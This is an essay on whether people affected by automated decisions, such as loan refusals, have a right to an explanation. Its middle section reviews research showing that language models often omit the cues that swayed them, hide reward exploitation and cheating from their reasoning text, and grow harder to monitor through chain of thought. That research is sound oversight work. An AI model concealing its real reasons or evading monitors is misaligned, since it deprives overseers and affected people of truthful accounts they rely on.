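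Vredenburgh thinks that to hold institutions to account, people need to know the relevant rule and the main reasons in its favour. To plan, they need to know what generally causes the outcome that the institution cares about. For a loan, this means knowing what helps borrowers repay, whereas Wachter and colleagues propose explaining which change in the data would alter one model's output.

The third condition, cost, is hard to meet because simple explanations may leave out what matters, complex ones are hard to understand, and personal ones are expensive to prepare. Vredenburgh proposes giving people a general description of the rules and free access to experts who can help them use it, as case workers help people with welfare claims. Because these experts would see many cases, they could also notice patterns that no single applicant could.

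A general description of how a system works can be enough to expose a mistake in an individual case. The Australian government used an algorithm to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The algorithm estimated their fortnightly income by averaging their yearly income. Many of them had seasonal or irregular work, so the estimates were too high for fortnights when they had earned little or nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show why their debt notices were wrong without a separate explanation of each one.

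Similarly, the applicant with 33 points would need only the lender's formula to calculate her score, find the easiest way to reach 40 and see how the lender counts her years of work. It's harder to see how this would work for a model with 300 inputs, because a short description of the model may be false in her case. Vredenburgh accepts that some decisions can't be described both simply and accurately. If the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or withholds something a person is entitled to, the right may rule out the opaque method. For other benefits, a more abstract explanation may be acceptable.

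Vredenburgh also admits that people who are told why they lost a benefit can't use that explanation to overturn the decision if there is no appeals process. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) makes the same point with a website that removes a post and tells the user when it did so, but offers no way to appeal. It also describes people who receive an explanation that they can't verify or challenge. The right to explanation is therefore one of several protections that work together, and someone who has only that right may be able to do very little with it.

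### Karlan and Kugelberg's denial, and the replies

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right to an explanation of a whole automated system, and a right based on public reason, the idea that power must rest on reasons all citizens could accept. They conclude that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what its defenders want. They also see a double standard, because defenders ask for more justification of automated decisions than of comparable policies based on science.

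The credit example gives some support to the view that explanations are unnecessary. The applicant can find the false report of a missed payment by checking her record. A regulator who compares approval rates is more likely than she is to discover that the rule on parental leave disadvantages women. If the lender uses 300 inputs, it may be unable to produce a faithful explanation that she can understand. A critic could accept everything Vredenburgh claims about self-advocacy and still prefer access to records, regular audits and a good appeals process to explanations.

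Karlan and Kugelberg concede that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified individual decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. The experiments so far can't settle how rare they are, because nobody has counted the wrong decisions that only an explanation would reveal. Rarity also isn't always a good argument against a right. A safeguard may have to cover everyone, as a defendant's right to a lawyer does, because nobody can identify in advance the few who need it. That reply works only if the safeguard is cheap enough, so the cost of explanations matters as much as how often they help. For simple models the cost is evidently bearable, since American lenders have been paying it for decades.

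Buijsman gives a reason to think the exceptional cases follow more of a pattern than Karlan and Kugelberg suppose. People contest decisions because of wrong data, missing information or bad reasoning. Access to data deals with the first two. But someone who agrees with all the facts may still dispute what the decision-maker concluded from them, and to do that she needs to know the reasoning. General information about a system's aims and accuracy lets people object to the system as a whole, but a generally acceptable system can still reason badly about one person. Buijsman concludes that organisations should avoid using opaque AI in ways that largely replace human decisions, and should give it supporting roles in which people can explain the final decision without referring to the AI.

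Huang and Grote object that the alternatives leave out the individual's agency. If experts certify models and regulators test them, the applicant may get a better decision but still can't do anything about it herself. This objection works only if it matters that *she* can act, and not just that someone corrects the error. Vredenburgh's argument seems to need that assumption too. An explanation would still be a means, but to the applicant's control over her own affairs, and a regulator's audit is a poor substitute for that.

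Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) take a position between the two sides. They argue that an explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and people can check it. They also argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in some decisions, where the criteria can't be fixed in advance and have to be discovered along the way. Demanding full explanations would make such decisions systematically worse. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation, though organisations may still owe full explanations in particular cases on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

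The two camps are closer on general explanations than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) repeat Babic and Cohen's earlier objection to post-hoc explanations and want organisations to give good reasons for using the model and for the way it distributes benefits and harms. Vredenburgh also asks for reasons in favour of the rule, and doesn't usually require an account of what motivated a particular decision. Their disagreement is harder to resolve when an applicant accepts that the rule is generally sound but thinks it has gone wrong in her case. She can check this herself if the rule is a formula with three inputs, but not if it is a complex model. She therefore most needs an individual explanation when lenders find it hardest to give a faithful one.

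## Explanations that language models write about themselves

Language models can write a clear reason for any individual output, which seems to remove this difficulty, but the stated reason may not be the real one. Suppose the bank gives each application to a language model, which recommends refusing one applicant and adds, "Her debt is high compared with her income." Anyone can understand that sentence, but the model could have written it even if it had recommended refusal because of her postcode. A bank could attach such a sentence to every refusal and appear to meet an explainability requirement without anyone learning why the model recommended refusal.

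### Computation, reasoning text and justification

People use the phrase "the model's reasoning" for three different things. The *computation* is the arithmetic the model does to turn the file into a recommendation. It involves billions of numbers, and people can read only fragments of it. The *reasoning text*, or chain of thought, is what many current models write before they answer, to work through the case in ordinary sentences. The model draws on this text as it continues, so the text can affect the answer, but so can influences that don't appear in it. The *justification* is what the model writes for the user after it has made the recommendation, so it can't have contributed to that recommendation.

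*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that justifications become a "fabricated paper trail" when they don't reflect how the decision was made. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation can also change the decision. A bank that makes its model explain every recommendation may therefore get different recommendations than it would without explanations.

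Users often see only the model's justification. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares what AI companies let their customers inspect, in May 2026 OpenAI supplied summaries of the reasoning text but not the text itself. Anthropic's practice varied by model, and some omitted the text by default.

### Measuring faithfulness with a planted cue

Researchers rely on indirect tests because they can't directly compare a model's explanation with its computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that these tests rest on different assumptions and sometimes give conflicting results.

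In the best-known test, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with an added cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue presumably caused the switch, and a faithful text should mention it. The faithfulness rate is

texts that disclose the cue ÷ cases in which the cue changed the answer.

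Suppose researchers add a cue that suggests an answer to each of 1,000 questions, and the model switches to the suggested answer on 200 of them. If 50 of those 200 explanations disclose the cue, the disclosure rate is 25 percent. The rate excludes the other 800 cases because the cue had no visible influence on the answer.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this design in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They added six kinds of cue to questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge. When a cue changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25 percent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), so a detailed explanation is no more reliable than a brief one. Young also reports that when training led models to exploit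 cues for a reward, they disclosed doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the models disclosed the cue in their reasoning for 7,161 of them (69.7 percent). Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test and 39 percent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure, so the higher rates are not good evidence of rapid progress since 2025. A second method of classifying the same 10,276 reasoning texts gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent.

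The kind of cue also made a large difference:

| Cue in Young's test | Answers it changed | Reasoning texts that disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question include an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

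The two lowest rates are the most worrying for a bank, whose files are full of earlier decisions and other people's opinions.

Models mentioned the cue much less often in their justifications than in their reasoning texts. With a simple keyword search, Young found a mention in about 87.5 percent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young infers that models systematically suppress the cue in what they show users. The counts don't establish suppression, since a final answer may leave out most of the reasoning text. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn of the cue.

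*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found something similar with medical questions. Misleading cues led Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to give the suggested wrong answer in 74 to 85 percent of cases. Claude mentioned the cue about half the time, and the other two almost never did.

A cue test can reveal an omission but can't show that an explanation is complete, because a model might mention the professor's opinion and omit everything else that affected its answer. The measured disclosure rate may also be a little too low, since some answers switch to the suggested one by chance and leave the model with nothing to disclose.

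### Other tests and some better results

Researchers also look for contradictions. They might ask whether one river is longer than another, then swap the rivers and ask again. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats the same yes-or-no answer to both questions, supported by a different argument each time, as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

Researchers can also test a stated reason by removing the problem it names. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small models quiz questions with several possible answers, each described in a short profile. A model might say it rejected a film because the profile gave no date for the director's death. Rastogi then added a date and asked again. In one run with three models, supplying the missing fact changed the choice significantly more often than adding an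 irrelevant sentence of similar length, so the stated reasons had some effect on the choice. The effect was not significant with three other models, or when the original three had six options instead of four. About 32 percent of the specific reasons were false because the profile already contained the fact that the model had called missing. In a lending decision, a loan officer could catch this kind of error by checking the applicant's file.

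Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, approach the matter from the opposite direction. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If the model really refused the applicant because of her debt, an observer who reads that explanation should be better at guessing how it would treat someone with less debt. They measure

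(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

Mayne and colleagues tested whether language models' explanations help observers predict the models' answers. They asked 18 models questions about topics such as heart disease, income and whether an employee would quit, and used five other language models as observers. Seeing the explanations reduced the observers' prediction errors by between 11 and 37 percent. For example, an increase in accuracy from 70 to 79 percent would be a 30 percent reduction in errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some access to how they reach their answers, and it counts against the view in *From Plausible to Actionable* that their explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection.

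However, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

These results conflict less with the cue tests than the papers' titles suggest. Explanations can be informative on average and still omit a decisive influence in many cases. An inspector who reads thousands of them can learn from them overall, but the applicant has only one and can't tell whether it is misleading.

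### Reasoning text as a tool of oversight

AI developers read reasoning text mainly to catch systems doing something they shouldn't. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In practice, another AI model often does the monitoring by reading the first model's actions, its reasoning text or both.

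OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning text can work far better than watching its actions and outputs alone. This is compatible with the results of the cue tests, because a monitor needs the text to reveal any misbehaviour, not to give a complete account of the computation. If a task is too hard for the model to do without written working, much of the work has to appear in the text, just as most people have to do long division on paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, recommended investing in this method but called it imperfect and possibly fragile.

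The method therefore depends on how much a model can do without writing and how well it can control what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI published reassuring results on the second point, finding that models were surprisingly poor at controlling their reasoning text when told to.

Later results are less reassuring. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied how each stage of development affects the two abilities. Models that predicted text better after initial training could also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Later training, which rewards successful behaviour, could increase models' control over their written reasoning, as could training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent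 models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover compiles more evidence linking text prediction to unwritten reasoning and urges all leading companies to publish their figures.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some properties that make systems monitorable are weakening faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about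 6 minutes.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning text, although they rarely sustained this over tens of thousands of words. The institute had told them to leave it out, so the result doesn't show how often they would do so without instructions. When a monitor could see only their actions, recent models escaped detection more often than earlier ones in a weak simulated environment. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is difficult to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own.

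A model's visible reasoning is most dependable when a task is too long for the model to do without writing out its steps. Assessing one loan application is probably a short task for a current model, so its visible reasoning may be least dependable for the kind of decision that explainability requirements cover.

Requirements could also make the text worse if developers respond by training models to write more acceptable reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety document for its Gemini 4 Argon model on a small experiment in which the training process had access to the reasoning text. The share of the model's attempts to cheat at its tasks that went unmentioned in the text rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the training process didn't have access to the text, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

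Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model when its reasoning text is informative about its output. This improved monitoring of three models whose reasoning text had become less revealing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions and proposes an indicator for each, so that outsiders could see which one had failed.

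### Whether an invented reason has any value

If explanations are a means to oversight and user empowerment, an unfaithful one usually fails the requirement, however clear it is. If an applicant's refusal letter gives her debt as the reason when the model relied on her postcode, she may pay off the debt and be refused again, or contest a reason that made no difference.

As Fok and Weld argued, an unfaithful reason may still help with a single decision if people can check it. But a loan officer who uses it this way is treating it as a pointer to evidence and learns nothing about the model.

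People who value explanation for its own sake want the bank to give the applicant its actual reasons, even if doing so achieves nothing further. Suppose a manager rejects a job candidate out of dislike and asks a colleague to think of a reason for the letter. The candidate may never find out and may even feel well treated, but the manager still hasn't explained the decision to her. The colleague's reason might be good enough to justify the rejection, but it isn't why the manager rejected her. On this view an invented reason seems to have no value as an explanation, so the view is stricter in this respect than the instrumental one, which allows the exception.

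An invented reason can become a real one if somebody adopts it. Suppose the loan officer reads the model's sentence about debt, checks the figures, and decides that they justify refusing a loan he would otherwise have approved. Debt is now his reason, and the bank can honestly give it to the applicant, whatever produced the model's recommendation. A judge who signs an opinion drafted by a clerk adopts its reasons in much the same way. If the officer only pastes the sentence into a letter, nobody at the bank has refused the applicant for that reason.

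### The legal standing of a self-written justification

The AI Act's articles on high-risk systems don't mention faithfulness. A provider could list the justification in its instructions as a technical capability for explaining outputs. But the instructions must be correct, so the provider would need evidence that the text reports the actual reasons for a recommendation before describing it that way. The provider could honestly state a disclosure rate of 25 percent, but that would amount to a warning against relying on the text. It would then have to give the loan officer some other way to interpret recommendations correctly, as Article 14 requires. A fluent text alone could leave the officer worse off, since explanations have sometimes led people to agree more often with wrong outputs.

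The technical documentation must include an assessment of the measures that help deployers interpret outputs, so an authority has good grounds to ask for the results of faithfulness tests. The authority could ask for tests that use loan files instead of quiz questions and include cues such as a note that another bank has already refused the customer. Once the high-risk duties apply, a provider that has never run such a test would find it hard to show that its explanation screen works. No finished European standard specifies the test or an acceptable rate.

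The applicant's rights depend on which law she uses. The GDPR entitles her to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to her data, so an invented justification isn't enough. US credit law likewise requires the lender's actual reasons. Article 86 of the AI Act is less clear, because it requires the bank to explain the "main elements of the decision". If the officer checked the debt and decided on that basis, the bank can name debt as a main element even if the model's recommendation was based on something else, though it must still describe the model's role truthfully. If the officer followed the recommendation without checking, a copied justification might be clear, but a court would have good reason to find that it wasn't meaningful.

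The applicant would struggle to prove under any of these laws that the reason was invented. The bank can test the reason before sending the letter by changing the debt figure and rerunning the application several times.

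## Whether an explanation is owed out of respect, whatever it achieves

Suppose the bank no longer needs explanations for any practical purpose. Its model makes as few mistakes as any method could and treats men and women alike. A reviewer catches the remaining mistakes before any letter goes out, and applicants can use a reliable simulator to plan. The bank then refuses a woman a loan, and the refusal is correct by every legal standard. When she asks why, a clerk politely tells her that nobody at the bank knows.

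If explanations are only a means, she has lost nothing, unless they have a use this description leaves out. *Hidden risks* (Rebera et al., 2025) describes "hermeneutic harm", which people suffer when they can't make sense of, or come to terms with, something unwelcome that has happened to them. Even a flawless system can cause it. The applicant may wonder for months whether the bank knows something about her that she doesn't. An explanation might end her wondering, though Rebera and colleagues expect some of this harm to remain even if every system could be understood. But an explanation that brings relief is still a means, and talking to someone sympathetic might work as well. The sense that the clerk's answer is wrong doesn't yet show that the bank owed her an explanation for its own sake.

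### A just society that nobody understands

Kate Vredenburgh, who defended a right to explanation as a means to self-advocacy, also thinks some explanations are valuable apart from their uses. In *Freedom at Work* (2022), she imagines an unjust society with trustworthy, all-knowing oracles. An oracle predicts that the society will become just within five years, and it does. A central algorithmic system now distributes benefits and burdens and administers the laws, but only the oracles can understand it. Citizens know that their society is just, because the oracle is reliable, but they don't know what makes it just. Vredenburgh expects many readers to find this objectionable even if the society is perfectly just.

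The argument behind the story can be set out in four steps:

1. People can't help taking some stance towards the institutions that shape their lives, from endorsement to opposition. It is valuable for its own sake that this stance fits what the institutions are really like and rests on reasons the person can grasp.
2. Having such a stance partly consists in understanding why the institutions are just or unjust.
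3. To understand this is to grasp a correct explanation of it.
4. Explanations of this kind are therefore valuable for their own sake.

Vredenburgh draws on Hegel's idea that people are fully free only if they can also experience their actions as free, which requires being able to identify with the institutions they live under. Where institutions don't deserve that identification, seeing them accurately is still a kind of freedom. Vredenburgh compares this to finding out that a friend is only pretending to care, which most people would rather know even if the friendship was pleasant.

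Some of the story's force may come from practical worries. Citizens who don't understand the system couldn't repair it, and without the oracles they couldn't tell if it went wrong. We can remove these worries by adding that the oracles never die, report on the system every morning and fix whatever breaks. That eases some of the discomfort, but it also removes the part of Vredenburgh's own case that concerns what people do with their understanding. For example, no job description covers every situation, and a teacher who understands what schools are for can fill the gaps well. But a teacher without that understanding could get good advice from an oracle instead.

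An oracle can't endorse the society on a citizen's behalf. If it matters that her endorsement is her own and rests on reasons she understands, then she lacks something that good advice can't supply. The story can't prove that this matters. A reader who cares only about how well people's lives go, and is sure that the oracles' society makes them go well, has no reason to accept that her endorsement matters.

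Even if the argument succeeds, it supports fewer explanations than one might expect. Vredenburgh thinks people mostly need to understand what an institution is for and how it works, and seldom why an algorithm produced a particular output. For example, a prisoner gains nothing of this kind by learning why an algorithm set her bail at a particular amount if nobody's freedom should depend on being able to pay bail. Vredenburgh says much of the concern about opaque models is misdirected, and worries more about workers who can't see the purpose of their work. Online platforms, for instance, split jobs into such small tasks that people who label images may not know what the images are for.

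The rules inside a system sometimes do matter. When the US state of Indiana automated welfare, the new system treated any error in an applicant's paperwork as a "failure to cooperate", and refusals doubled to more than a million in three years. Someone who learns of that rule has a reason to think the system served to police poor people. But a general rule like this is a global explanation, and she didn't need to know how the system handled any one file.

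For the refused applicant, the argument supports a claim to know how the bank lends and what can be said for lending that way. It gives her little claim to know why she scored 450, so legal rights to an explanation of an individual decision need some other justification. The argument also doesn't require the bank to make her understand. Vredenburgh thinks that would be too burdensome and would intrude on people who have other things to do, so it is enough to make the explanations available.

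### Whether opaque systems dehumanise people

Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, accepts that explanations have many practical benefits but argues that they are also valuable in themselves, because unexplainable systems can be dehumanising. Colaner defends this with three independent arguments, from participation, from knowledge and from actualisation. Arguments of these kinds can be spelled out for the refused applicant roughly as follows:

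| Argument | Premise about people | Premise about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | To treat someone as a person is to let her take part in important decisions about her | She can't take part in a decision if nobody can tell her its grounds |
| Knowledge | To treat someone as a person is to let her know the truth about what happens to her | She doesn't know why the bank refused her |
| Actualisation | To treat someone as a person is to let her develop her abilities and direct her own life | She has nothing to respond to or learn from |

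Each pair of premises implies that the bank has treated her as less than a person, and that explaining would be good even if it had no further benefit.

On this reconstruction, the argument from participation supports a hearing better than it supports an explanation. An applicant still hasn't taken part in a final decision when the clerk explains it to her. She does take part if the bank explains its provisional grounds and lets her answer them, but the explanation is then a means of taking part. The argument from actualisation also seems to concern effects, since it depends on what people become when institutions give them reasons, which is partly an empirical matter. An applicant with a good simulator can already direct her finances.

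The argument from knowledge comes closest to making explanation an end in itself, because someone who has grasped a true explanation already has the knowledge in question. But ignorance alone doesn't dehumanise anyone. A couple who don't know why it rained on their wedding day can't complain of being dehumanised. The applicant's complaint is that someone made a decision about her and didn't explain it.

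Showing that opacity dehumanises people also doesn't establish that explanation is valuable in itself. If opaque systems lead bank staff to think of customers as numbers, explanations can protect customers from that, but this value is only instrumental, like that of seat belts. To show that explanation has intrinsic value, Colaner needs the claim that deciding about people without giving them reasons *itself* dehumanises them.

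### Reasons as something due to a person

Legal theorists have developed that claim most fully for courts. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) compare several theories of why people in a legal case should have procedural rights and ask what each implies when judges use AI tools.

Two of the theories provide no reason to explain a decision that is already correct, such as the correct refusal. Richard Posner's economic approach aims to minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and the procedures that prevent them, so it would give people an explanation only if the errors this prevented would have cost more than the explanation. Ronald Dworkin held that people have a moral right to a correct decision, even when society would gain more from a wrong one, but he gave them procedural rights only as far as they need them to secure that decision.

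A dignity theory does. Metikoš and van Domselaar attribute to Jeremy Waldron the view that a person in a legal case isn't an object for the court to decide about, but an autonomous and responsible person whom the court should inform and consult. Applied to explanations, the argument runs:

1. Anyone with power over people who can understand and answer reasons should treat them as people who can do so.
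2. To decide something important about such a person and not tell her why is to treat her as an object to be sorted.
3. So the decision-maker owes her reasons, even if they make no difference to the outcome.

One difficulty is that the argument rests on a person's ability to reason. A man with advanced dementia may be unable to follow an explanation of why he lost his benefits, but it would be strange to conclude that an official may treat him like an object. Theorists who take what Metikoš and van Domselaar call a relational approach argue instead that people's sense of their own worth depends on how others treat them, including courts and public offices. On this approach, an official might owe the man patience and a kind word, and owe his daughter the reasons. So respect seems to be the more basic duty, and it requires giving reasons to people who can use them as reasons.

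It is also unclear how accurate the reasons must be. Metikoš and van Domselaar think a dignity theory favours explanations of the particular case over general explanations of the software, since the person wants to take part in her own case. But they also think it allows explanations that only approximate what the model did, because she can take part if the judge gives her reasons that she can dispute. They add that nobody may make up the reasons.

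This makes sense for a judge who stands behind the reasons in the judgment. But if the bank puts an invented reason in a refusal letter, the applicant may argue against it in good faith while the bank knows it isn't the real one. Anyone who argues from respect should count that as a further insult. Respect requires the bank to be sincere about what its reasons were and how sure it is of them, but not to give a complete account of the computation.

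Critics accuse dignity theorists of "procedural fetishism", meaning that they value procedures that cost money and improve nothing. Explanations can also make a bad system look respectable. Metikoš and van Domselaar give the example of a system that profiles people by ethnicity but whose explanations show no sign of bias. The American legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban reply that procedural rights can be valuable in themselves without solving every problem. This at least partly answers the complaint about cost. Preventing false respectability requires other safeguards, because explaining a discriminatory decision courteously does not make it less discriminatory.

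### Trust after consent

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2022), take a different route, which starts from informed consent. When a customer agrees to let a company use her data, she agrees to something under a description. The company can describe its system in general terms beforehand. But a system that keeps learning may use her data in ways that nobody could have predicted, so no description given at the start can be complete. Kim and Routledge's argument is:

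1. Consent to algorithmic decisions is incomplete unless the company gives the customer an assurance that she can trust it.
2. A company's readiness to explain itself afterwards is uniquely helpful in giving her that assurance.
3. So a right to explanations after the event uniquely helps to complete her consent.

They compare asking for consent to making a promise. Someone who says "I promise" invites another person to rely on her, and it is wrong to betray trust one has invited. A company that asks customers to accept its terms likewise invites them to trust that it will answer for what it does.

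People whom the company has harmed or wronged therefore have a right to a "remedial" explanation of what happened. Everyone else whose data it uses has a right to an "updating" explanation, because trust should change with the evidence. For instance, people who prove to a website that they are human by picking out traffic lights may be helping to train systems for cars or military drones. Someone who objects to military uses needs to know about this to decide whether to keep trusting the company.

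Kim and Routledge mostly treat explanation as a means. They argue that customers need evidence that a company is trustworthy, and that its willingness to explain is one kind of evidence. They call this willingness uniquely helpful, but elsewhere they describe it as a fitting sign of accountability that is "perhaps not exhaustive". They also suggest that a government with its own right to explanations could reassure customers, much as official approval reassures patients about a drug. If an inspector's approval can provide some of this reassurance, better inspection could presumably provide more.

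One part of their argument differs from the rest because it treats an explanation as part of an apology rather than a means to one. They hold that people who have suffered a wrong should get an apology as well as money, and that a genuine apology includes an explanation. For example, someone who says "I'm sorry, but I won't tell you what I did" has hardly apologized.

Kim and Routledge's main example is the Apple Card, a credit card Apple launched with the bank Goldman Sachs in 2019. David Hansson's credit limit was twenty times that of his wife, Jamie, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. In 2021 New York's financial regulator reported finding no unlawful discrimination in the card's lending, though it criticised how the bank had dealt with customers. If no one had wronged Jamie Hansson, then on their account she had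 no right to a remedial explanation. She could still ask for an updating one, which they say people need partly to find out whether anyone has wronged them.

The appeal to consent also limits the argument. Kim and Routledge accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where an organisation doesn't need consent. A benefits office doesn't ask claimants to agree before it assesses them, and the police don't ask suspects. People can't avoid these decisions, so a theory of what decision-makers owe people should probably address them more fully.

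### Whether every supposed end is a means

A sceptic can object that everyone in this debate recommends explanation for the sake of some further good. Vredenburgh wants people to have a well-founded view of their institutions, Colaner wants to prevent dehumanisation, dignity theorists want respect, and Kim and Routledge want justified trust. These are larger goals than correcting a credit file, but the sceptic would conclude that explanation is still a means to them.

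Telling the applicant why the bank refused her may be part of treating her with respect, just as keeping a promise is part of being faithful rather than a cause of it. The sceptic assumes that whatever we do for the sake of a further good must cause that good. Exercise does cause health, and a pill with the same effects would serve as well. But no pill could make someone faithful if she went on breaking her promises.

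Vredenburgh says that an explanation is part of one's stance towards society, rather than a tool for working out that stance. Following Korsgaard, Vredenburgh holds that explanations are valuable as ends, though their value comes from the importance of relating to one's society in the right way. The sceptic is right that their value has a further source, but wrong to infer that it must be instrumental.

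Asking whether something else could replace the explanation helps to show whether explaining only causes the applicant to feel respected or is part of respecting her. If the explanation mattered only because it made her feel respected, the bank could send her flowers instead, provided they worked as well. But if a man promises to help a friend move house and doesn't turn up, flowers may mend the friendship, but he has still broken his promise. Someone who thinks that explaining is part of respect will likewise say that the bank still owes the applicant an explanation, even if flowers make her feel respected.

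This reply shows that explaining could be part of respect, but not that it is. People make many respectful decisions without giving reasons. Voters don't owe the losing candidate an explanation, and a woman who turns down a second date may keep her reasons to herself. Lottery organisers can tell the losers only that the draw was fair without insulting them.

The bank differs from all of these because it has collected facts about the applicant, judged that she falls short of a standard, and made a decision that affects her life. A lottery doesn't judge anyone, and the shopper has little power over the baker. If judging people and having power over them are what make silence disrespectful, the duty to explain is clearest for courts, schools and benefits offices. It is nearly as clear for lenders and large employers, and it hardly applies to a service that recommends films. Such a duty is much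 narrower than a general requirement that AI systems be explainable.

It also isn't clear how much this duty weighs against other things. Suppose a readable model wrongly refuses 60 creditworthy applicants in every thousand, while an opaque model wrongly refuses 50. If the bank chooses the readable model out of respect, it can give everyone reasons, but it wrongly refuses ten more people. Those ten might say that getting the decision right is also part of respecting them. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) follows Vredenburgh in separating the case for access to explanations from the case for a right to them, because a right has to justify the burden it puts on others. The argument from respect supports access, but it doesn't establish a right until its defenders can say what burden it justifies.

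### Human decision-makers are opaque too

A loan officer may sincerely say that he refused an applicant because of her debt when the real reason was her accent or his own bad mood. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making has such problems. They argue that AI is often little worse, and that some proposed rules hold it to an unrealistically high standard because people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a similar conclusion from another research team, which warns that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people could harm society. The magazine rightly adds that the algorithms must first be shown to be more accurate in fields such as hiring and health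 care.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) give two arguments for a double standard of transparency and identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

Two differences between AI and human decision-makers could support a higher standard for AI. As Metikoš and van Domselaar note, a faulty AI tool affects many people at once, while a poor judge affects only those who come before that judge. It is also reasonable to ask more of people where they have more control. A bank can choose a readable model over an opaque one to assess applications, but it can't hire a loan officer whose brain it can read.

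Under the argument from respect, a bank can't excuse a program's unexplained decision on the grounds that its staff have always been bad at explaining theirs. If the clerk had said, "My colleague refused you, and he won't say why," the applicant would have the same complaint. She is asking the bank to answer for its decision, whether a person or a program produced the score.

The comparison does affect how much the bank must tell her. If respect required a full account of what caused a decision, no judge or loan officer could ever have shown respect. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that Zerilli and colleagues take judges as their model because judges must give reasons that others can examine, even though nobody can inspect their thoughts. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, argues for keeping the existing human standard when public authorities use AI. The authority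 then stays fully responsible for the decision, and people can question it in ordinary language. This standard is demanding in one way, because somebody at the authority has to be able to answer.

### Whether there are any reasons to give

Another objection is that nobody may be able to answer, because the model's output has causes but no reasons behind it. Taylor illustrates the distinction with a stolen car. An engineer who asks for an explanation may want to know what force broke the window, while a friend of the thief wants to know his reason for stealing it, meaning something he thought counted in favour of the theft.

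Taylor argues that many motives for wanting explanations of automated decisions call for information about reasons, which may be difficult or impossible to get from an automated system. We may be able to find out which factors made a difference to the decision, but such a factor needn't be a reason. Vredenburgh mentions companies that assess job applicants from video interviews, and asks why anyone's facial movements should predict how well they will do a job. Suppose a candidate learns that she would have been hired if she had raised her eyebrows more often. She has a true counterfactual explanation, but she still doesn't know the employer's reason for rejecting her.

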